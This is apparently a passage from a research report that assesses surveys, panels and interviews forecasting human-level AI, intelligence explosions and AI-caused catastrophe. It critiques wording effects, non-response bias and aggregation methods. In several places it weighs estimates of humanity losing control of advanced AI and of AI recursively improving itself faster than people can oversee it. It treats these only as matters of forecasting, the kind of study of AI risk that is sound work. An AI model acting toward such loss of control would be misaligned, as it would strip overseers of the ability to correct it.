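The remaining 282 answered the version closest to superintelligence. They estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI and within thirty. The question accepted machines that were either "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine no more able than the first HLMI would qualify if it cost a hundredth as much. Even with this looser threshold, the median answer for two years was only 10%. For thirty years it was 60%, up from 50% in 2016.

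These answers fit a takeoff of many years or decades better than the takeoff in *AI 2027*. The combined forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that vastly better machines would follow within two years. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 1% chance of both. Different people answered the two questions, and those who expect HLMI soon may also expect a faster takeoff, so the true figure could be several times higher. That would still be low for a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published eighteen months later as their best guess at the most likely course of events.

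Grace and colleagues similarly conclude from the three versions together that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a substantial possibility. That view is much less confident than the forecast in *Situational Awareness*, but it also differs sharply from El Louadi's dismissal of the whole idea, since more than three quarters of those who judged the argument in 2023 gave it a chance above 20%.

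### Hopes, fears and the pace of development

Almost everyone who took the 2023 survey estimated the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Grace and colleagues found that 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome (the question's example was human extinction). The median probability for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

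Among respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. A journalist could therefore truthfully report from the same survey that most AI researchers are optimistic, or that most of them see a real risk of catastrophe.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in more than 90 countries and asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own summary, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The team valued the replies as a guide to how researchers see the risks rather than as predictions.

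This is compatible with the AI Impacts results because the two surveys measured different things. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. Many of the AI Impacts respondents seem to have felt that way. When the group asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. People answer an open question with what is already on their minds, so they may never mention an outcome that they would consider if asked for its probability.

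The UCL team complained that the wide range of views among researchers was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom lead AI companies (Tech Brew, 2025). The surveys support this complaint in one respect, since the dates that Amodei, Altman and Musk gave for their various thresholds are far earlier than the AI Impacts respondents' 2047. However, the three men made their forecasts a year or two after the survey, when AI had progressed further.

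In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 675 respondents which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a rate slower than the current one, 27% chose the current rate and 38% chose a faster one.

Three years later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The rise from about a third to more than half is not good evidence of a major change of opinion, because the two surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked respondents which speed would make them optimistic, not which policy they supported, and did not offer a complete stop as an option. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a little more caution with people who want the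 work to end.

The 2026 figure is a sign of unease among AI researchers, but it can't establish how common that unease is because the survey's population, response rate and wording are unknown. Although the headline mentions self-improving systems, a majority in favor of slowing down doesn't mean that a majority expects an intelligence explosion. A researcher might want a slowdown because of cyberattacks, job losses or the concentration of power.

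### How wording changes the answers

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was even larger in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation.

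Grace and colleagues do not know why. One difference is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Another is that respondents reached the FAOL question just after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

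The same inconsistency affects forecasts about AI researchers, the occupation that matters most for an intelligence explosion. In 2023, respondents expected the full automation of AI researchers' jobs to come later than HLMI, although a machine that could do every task could also do AI research. The survey therefore supports either an earlier or a later date for when researchers expected AI to start building its own successors, depending on which forecast is used.

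Most AI researchers had probably never worked out a date before the survey, and the wording of the question influenced the date they gave, so neither 2047 nor 2116 is their settled opinion. News stories that mention only 2047 make researchers sound much closer to the popular forecasts than stories that mention only 2116 would.

AI Impacts tested another difference in wording. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. It asked the other half for the probability that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Respondents who gave years put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

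AI Impacts assigned the two formats at random, so the groups should have held much the same views, and the format is the obvious explanation for the difference. The 17-year effect is larger than the entire shift in opinion between 2022 and 2023. That shift was still real, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of formats in both years and the dates moved within a single format. But the effect is a reason for caution about popular forecasts, because forecasters usually name a year, and people asked for a year seem to give earlier dates than people asked for a probability.

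Further choices come in when researchers combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that it takes several judgement calls to get from each person's three answers to one curve. AI Impacts first fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers. This curve, Fᵢ(t), estimates the probability that person i would give to HLMI arriving by year t. The group then averages the curves of all N people:

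F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The published date is the year in which the combined forecast, F(t), reaches 50%, which may differ from the median of respondents' individual dates. Suppose a fifth of respondents think HLMI will never come. Their curves stay at zero, so the other four fifths must average 62.5% before F(t) reaches 50%. A minority of firm sceptics can therefore delay the published date by many years, while the median of individual dates would move much less.

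The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. Half the respondents gave probabilities for FAOL at 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the latest year they considered was 2073. The published date of 2116 is 43 years later, so for this half of the sample, that date depends on how the gamma distribution continues after their last answer.

Estimates of extinction risk show similar effects. In 2023, one group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that this would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way the catastrophe could happen, so it can't be more probable than the catastrophe itself. The 2022 answers were inconsistent in the same way. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might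 be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or that describing a specific cause might make the outcome seem more likely.

Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect among members of the public in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Some participants saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of participants who answered in percentages.

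If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the 5% figure would mean almost nothing. Grace doubts that they would. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she argues that a person who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. This is a reasonable defence of the view that researchers take the risk seriously, but it doesn't make 5% a precise estimate.

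### The people who did not reply

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results misrepresent the field, no matter how many people answered.

Soon after the results appeared, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might lean towards an alarmist view. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told the magazine that he had declined to take part because many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people who already feared extinction from AI. If he is right, the questions could have led respondents to give higher estimates of risk, and sceptics like him could be missing from the sample.

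AI Impacts addressed both possibilities in its reply to critics, though it did not name Dietterich. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Half of the respondents considered everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so very few can have quit in protest at its content.

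Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power was also 5%. This is Grace's best evidence that worried activists did not produce that figure.

Dietterich, by contrast, is a sceptic who did not take part. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey why they had done so, and two of the 12 who responded objected to the effects they expected such research to have. Grace thinks this suggests that people who object on principle might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high.

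In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Suppose 10% of the non-respondents stayed away because they dismissed the whole subject and would have answered 0%, while the rest think like the respondents. The 58% would fall to about 53%, and the median would still be 5%. If one in six non-respondents were dismissive, the share would fall just below half and the median below 5%. So the result would hold even with a fair number of refusals like Dietterich's, but not with a very large number.

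Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. Most such characteristics had no clear connection with people's answers about HLMI. The shortage of industry researchers still matters because some of them have used systems that outsiders have never seen, though "industry" covers far more than the few frontier AI companies.

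Respondents who did their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date than 2047.

The UCL survey had more replies than AI Impacts' but is more exposed to this kind of bias. According to AI Impacts, the UCL survey's response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own, and 20% of the completed UCL questionnaires were apparently excluded. AI Impacts was defending its work against a rival, but the difference in response rates is large. Thousands of replies reduce random error, but they don't correct for differences in opinion between people who replied and people who didn't.

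Surveys by other teams partly check AI Impacts' results. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors. The 524 who replied gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. These surveys also had low response rates, and their questions were worded differently. But they make it unlikely that AI Impacts' methods produced the concern about catastrophe, even if those methods influenced how much concern its surveys found.

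### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that specialists in many subjects have predicted poorly. The answers themselves also give some reason for doubt, because they differ so widely that most must be badly wrong, and they change with irrelevant details of wording.

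Most respondents had not studied the question either. Only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. AI Impacts rightly cites this low figure as reassurance that people with strong opinions did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from experts with no particular interest in the question. Technical work such as training image classifiers does not require an opinion on when machines will replace surgeons.

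Researchers with more citations or more years in the field forecast similar dates for HLMI to those with fewer, although the groups compared were small, with between 36 and 65 people each. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years.

AI Impacts also asked respondents to estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending each answer at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years of the direct HLMI forecast. That estimate was probably too high, since 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been slower. Nobody knows how many areas of AI must reach human level before machines can do everything, so the method can't give a date for HLMI. But it does suggest that the 2116 date for FAOL fits poorly with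 what researchers had seen in their own work.

Researchers' judgment about which jobs are hardest to automate is also open to question. When AI Impacts asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) named computer and mathematical jobs. By November 2026, the AI100 panel listed mathematics and software development among the fields that AI was already transforming. The respondents may still prove right, but they may also have overestimated the difficulty of the work they know best, as most people would.

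Grace defends surveying researchers anyway because governments and companies can't avoid guessing. Any decision about whether to regulate AI already depends on somebody's expectations, and she prefers the stated guesses of thousands of informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She advises treating the numbers as rough estimates. A survey can also be good evidence of what a profession believes, even when the belief is a poor forecast. The AI Impacts surveys show that some people who work in AI take the risk of extinction seriously, and that expecting an intelligence explosion was not the majority view in the field.

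They can refute those claims only as of the time when researchers answered. The latest AI Impacts figures are from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The UCL team collected its answers in the summer of 2024, before companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. None of these respondents had seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years closer in a single eventful year, so researchers who answered the same questions today might well give much earlier dates. LEAP has newer forecasts, from a panel that includes other kinds of expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026.

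## What do standing panels of experts and superforecasters predict?

In spring 2026, the median expert on LEAP gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and quoting either date without that condition would misstate the forecast. The forecasters had seen the AI systems of early 2026, and their dates are about twenty years later than those in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*.

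### How a panel differs from a survey

AI Impacts invites a new set of authors to each of its surveys, so its results can change either because people changed their minds or because different people replied. A panel avoids this ambiguity by questioning the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such panel, LEAP. Since June 2025, LEAP has sent its members five or six questions roughly once a month. It is due to run for at least three years and repeat some questions.

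Most of the questions have answers that can eventually be checked. For example, LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving vehicles will provide by the end of 2030. Panelists saw an estimate of the current share (0.27% in late 2024) and the rules for settling the answer. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%, so it will be clear in 2031 which group was closer. Murphy and colleagues plan to identify the panelists who do best on such questions and examine their long-run forecasts. Accuracy about taxis doesn't guarantee accuracy about AGI, but it does give forecasters a track record, which a one-off survey without checkable questions can't provide.

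LEAP also requires more effort from participants. In the first three rounds, or "waves", the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90, compared with about 16 minutes for AI Impacts' questionnaire. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, which helps distinguish people who give the same number for different reasons. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy.

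### Who is on the panel

At launch, LEAP had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they invited highly cited researchers, technical staff at leading AI companies, prominent economists and researchers at think tanks. More than half of LEAP's experts work in policy or economics, whereas everyone in AI Impacts' surveys had published AI research.

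Of the roughly 4,000 people on LEAP's invitation lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Others joined by different routes, such as a recommendation from someone already invited. The 7% response rate is half that of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, though taking part in LEAP is a much larger commitment.

About 28% of the people who joined had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about risks from advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by giving some answers more weight and others less, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting works only for characteristics that researchers can measure, so a professor who ignored the invitation may have been more sceptical than a similar professor who accepted.

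Economists on the panel were no more sceptical than the others, and industry staff were no more optimistic. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a statistically significant difference, when about 20 would be expected by chance. But each group is small, and only 20 panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP could easily fail to detect any distinctive views among staff at frontier AI companies.

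Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts in the first three waves. When the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. Neither group is obviously more credible. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a study of an earlier contest run by the same institute, found the two about equally accurate on short-term questions.

### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

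Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, judged by the human standards of 2025, and at no more than five times the cost of a human worker. A footnote in the institute's post instead describes AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. That would be a higher standard of skill, so the forecast is best quoted with the full definition.

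Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it would. Experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by each date is the conditional chance multiplied by the 80% chance that it happens before 2100.

| By the end of | Chance if the panel ever agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
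|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So a panelist who gave the median answer to both questions thought there would probably be no agreement by 2050 that AGI exists. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, probably in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2047.

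Two parts of the definition could also make the predicted date later than the technology's arrival. Panelists had to predict when their colleagues would agree, and some colleagues may be hard to convince. The system also has to be on sale. An AGI that a company kept for its own research, as OpenBrain does with its best AIs in *AI 2027*, would not count, even if it had already started an intelligence explosion.

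In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task, including physical ones, by 2047. LEAP's experts gave a later date for an easier target, even though they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The two groups contain different kinds of expert and answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that opinion has moved towards later dates. But it counts against the assumption that any new survey would produce much earlier ones.

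LEAP's members raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 somewhat between Wave 1, in summer 2025, and Wave 8. They rated that impact on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank inventions the way seismologists rank earthquakes. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is an event that changes the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans.

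Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed (7.18 to 7.25). The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

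An intelligence explosion would presumably belong at level 10, to which experts gave an average probability of 11% and superforecasters 8.5%. Both groups treated it as a serious possibility within fourteen years, but not the most likely outcome. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts, because the institute considers the scale too subjective to establish which answer was right.

Wave 8 also included a more concrete measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters expected faster progress on this question, giving the same chance by 2028. The research organisation METR measured the best systems' time horizon at 1.5 hours when the survey opened and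 at just over three hours by the time it closed.

### What the panel was asked about AI research

A forecast of AGI is weak evidence about whether AI will speed up its own development. Wave 4, in November and December 2025, addressed that question more directly. The organisers designed it to collect forecasts about the mechanism by which AI might cause an explosion of AI capabilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

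The headline questions, however, were about things that such a process might affect. The median expert expected top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, and the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the same date. Experts expected beginners to make up only about 7% of new hires at big technology companies through 2040. They gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 three companies would each be worth at least $10 billion and have five or fewer full-time employees.

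Most of these answers describe strong growth rather than an explosion. If AI took over most research at these companies within five years, their value per employee might well rise by far more than 40%. But the answers are weak evidence of what panelists think about recursive self-improvement, because share prices also depend on competition and investors' moods, and some panelists thought there was a bubble.

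The question closest to AI research was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

LEAP's most quoted figure on fast progress comes from Wave 1, which described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the "rapid" scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. The scenarios also cover writing, robotics and other fields.

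Murphy and colleagues asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match when the institute surveys them at the end of 2030. Their first version, published on 10 November 2025, misreported the average answers, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, as the chance that the world would most closely match each scenario.

Readers pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. One compared the answers to a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, which is different from a 55% chance of winning. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both texts. Since 25 November 2025 the post has stated that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

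The two statements can describe very different beliefs. One forecaster might be sure that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both could answer 23%, since that is the average share the second forecaster expects, but only the second sees any chance that most panelists will choose "rapid".

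Nobody can recover the missing probabilities from the published average. At least one panelist later admitted to giving a probability anyway, and others probably did too, so the 23% may mix two kinds of answer.

The institute chose this unusual wording because it wanted to reward accurate forecasts. No official body will announce in 2030 that AI progress has been "rapid", so the institute used the panel's future verdict as a substitute. This made the question so confusing that even the people who wrote it misreported it.

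The scenarios also cover more outcomes than their descriptions suggest, because panelists had to choose the best match out of three. "Slow" therefore includes a future in which AI barely improves after 2025, and "rapid" includes one in which superintelligence arrives in 2028. The original summary in the post left out "best match", which made the forecast sound more specific than it was.

A later study by some of the same researchers gives more usable numbers because they are probabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used similar scenarios but asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists gave the rapid scenario an average of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. These are different people from LEAP's experts, so the results don't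 prove that 23% was too high.

The institute's short summaries have drawn other complaints. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the post about Wave 5, on when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting, lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in how people compare its forecasters with AI, but the advice to check the full question is sound.

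### What would follow from rapid progress

In later waves, panelists forecast the consequences of AI progress, assuming it was either slow or rapid by 2030. In Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026), they answered questions about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

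| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

How worried a person is likely to be therefore depends largely on how fast they expect AI to progress. Someone who otherwise agreed with the median expert would raise their estimate for this century fivefold if they switched from expecting the slow scenario to the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, the median expert also attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI.

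These estimates are still far below the near-certainty of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even assuming AI that could match or surpass the best human minds by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance of such a catastrophe this century. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning concerns superintelligence, which might not follow from the rapid scenario, but a panelist who accepted their argument and expected superintelligence soon afterwards would have given a figure much higher than 10%.

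Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Asked whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Yet the public was less hopeful in Wave 8, when 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

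The Forecasting Research Institute's latest published wave appears to be Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects rapid AI progress to raise US life expectancy to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow. It would also raise economic growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more.

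### Do experts disagree about AI or about its effects?

Forecasts of economic growth can differ because people expect different progress in AI or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues asked participants to forecast the US economy first without assuming a scenario and then under each of the three scenarios. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals (whom they call "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

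Most expected AI to improve a great deal and the economy to change little. Economists gave a combined 61.4% probability to the moderate and rapid scenarios, yet their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5% around both 2030 and 2050, close to the recent rate. They mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population and the historical record of other technologies, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

Under the rapid scenario, economists expected annual growth of 3.5% around 2050, superforecasters 4.0% and AI experts 5.3%. Economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but the US has seen similar growth and participation rates before. No group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some economists have discussed as a possible result of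 advanced AI.

The economists disagreed about how capable AI will become. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute is "about the AI, not about the economics".

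Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.4% a year without rapid progress and 3.4% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 percentage points. If instead both give it a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring growth of 3% and the other 6%, their forecasts differ by 0.42 points, over three times as much.

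The sample is a reason for caution because only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The calculation also requires each person's forecasts to be mathematically consistent, and on any given question between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts were not.

The result also depends on everyone imagining roughly the same AI. The rapid scenario sets a minimum level of capability, so one economist may have pictured AI that just reaches it while another pictured AI that soon improves itself far beyond it. If the second economist predicted faster growth for that reason, the calculation would count a disagreement about an intelligence explosion as a disagreement about economics.

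## Why do company researchers, academics and safety specialists disagree?

LEAP found few differences between types of expert, but few of its panelists worked for leading AI companies. In 25 interviews in August and September 2025, however, Field and colleagues found that staff of frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Participants offered several explanations for this divide, but nobody has properly tested any of them.

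### What the interviews found

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 (14%) agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. They found seven of the 25 by searching the academic literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through participants' recommendations and through contacts at MATS, a training programme in AI safety research that also funded the study. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics.

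Severin Field, the lead author, worked alone to sort the transcripts into themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. For the charts that compare groups, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify each anonymised transcript separately.

Twenty participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would magnify every other risk. In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. But the way participants were recruited made a high number likely, because people who write about self-improving AI, or who have friends in AI safety, have more reason than most to think the subject is important.

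Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed scepticism about explosive growth at some point in the conversation. Twenty ranked automated research among the gravest risks, so at least 11 must have both ranked it that way and expressed scepticism about explosive growth. These views are compatible, because an unlikely event can still be a grave risk. Neither the 20 nor the 16 therefore measures how many participants expected an intelligence explosion.

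In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay about the interviews, Field (2026) adds that 21 participants took a clear position on the path to automated research. Twelve expected continued scaling to produce AI that could match human AI researchers. Most of the others thought something was missing, such as memory, creativity or the judgment to tell a promising idea from a bad one. A PhD student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a field-changing idea in advance. If so, developers have no set of correct answers for training a model to find one.

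Where people worked did not fully determine their opinions. A professor gave one of the most confident accounts of the clear path, describing AI research as an enormous search through design choices and seeing no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A company researcher expected gradual change and rejected the "all or nothing" picture in which self-improvement suddenly starts working one day.

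The comparison is also based on seven company researchers and nine academics, five of whom were PhD students, so some of the apparent divide could be a difference in seniority. Field and colleagues did not draw a random sample and make no claim about a consensus.

Their results are also more than a year old, and some prominent people have since changed their minds. By September 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual takeoff, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

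### What could explain the divide?

One explanation is that company researchers have early access to new models. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside had also seen one objection after another turn out to be false. If access to unpublished results were the main cause of the disagreement, former company researchers should mostly share the company view, but the four former company researchers had mixed views. Four people are weak evidence, and their knowledge may have been out of date, but their views don't favour this explanation.

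Early access also can't explain why the groups draw different conclusions from progress they have all seen. A better explanation comes from *When AI Builds AI*, in which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that people's forecasts depend on their assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the dispute. For example, if AI writes most of a company's code, a researcher who thinks progress depends on running many experiments quickly will expect research to speed up, but one who thinks it depends on rare insights will not be impressed.

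If believers tend to leave universities for the high salaries and large research budgets of companies, the same divide could appear even if nobody learned anything at work. Testing this would require recording researchers' views before and after they change jobs, which nobody seems to have done. Christiano's case fits the explanation in one respect, since he announced his new view along with a move to the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. However, he went there to reduce the danger rather than out of enthusiasm for the technology.

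Companies have a motive to exaggerate to investors. One start-up founder in the study said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year. Investors also pay for promises of self-improvement. Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

But a financial motive explains public claims better than private ones. Field and colleagues promised anonymity, and company staff still described regular internal discussions of recursive self-improvement, which their leaders encouraged. The staff had little to gain from misleading an interviewer who wouldn't name them. But interviews can't rule out that they had persuaded themselves of something profitable, especially if they own shares.

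Academics also face pressure to be sceptical. One professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that anyone in academia who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But academics did not sound more like company staff in anonymous interviews, as we would expect if this pressure only stopped them from speaking openly.

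Academic norms could still influence which questions people think about. Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever consider this one, and few of AI Impacts' respondents had thought much about when HLMI might arrive. The academics may still be right. Their field has often failed to deliver what it promised, and demanding evidence gives them some protection against believing the next promise too easily.

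Field and colleagues also heard about differences between countries. A professor from China said that people there consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly want to make money from applications. Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative. In AI Impacts' survey, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI earlier than the others. These findings could both be true, because a person can expect HLMI early and still doubt that an explosion will follow. Neither shows that only people in Silicon Valley expect advanced AI soon.

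### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

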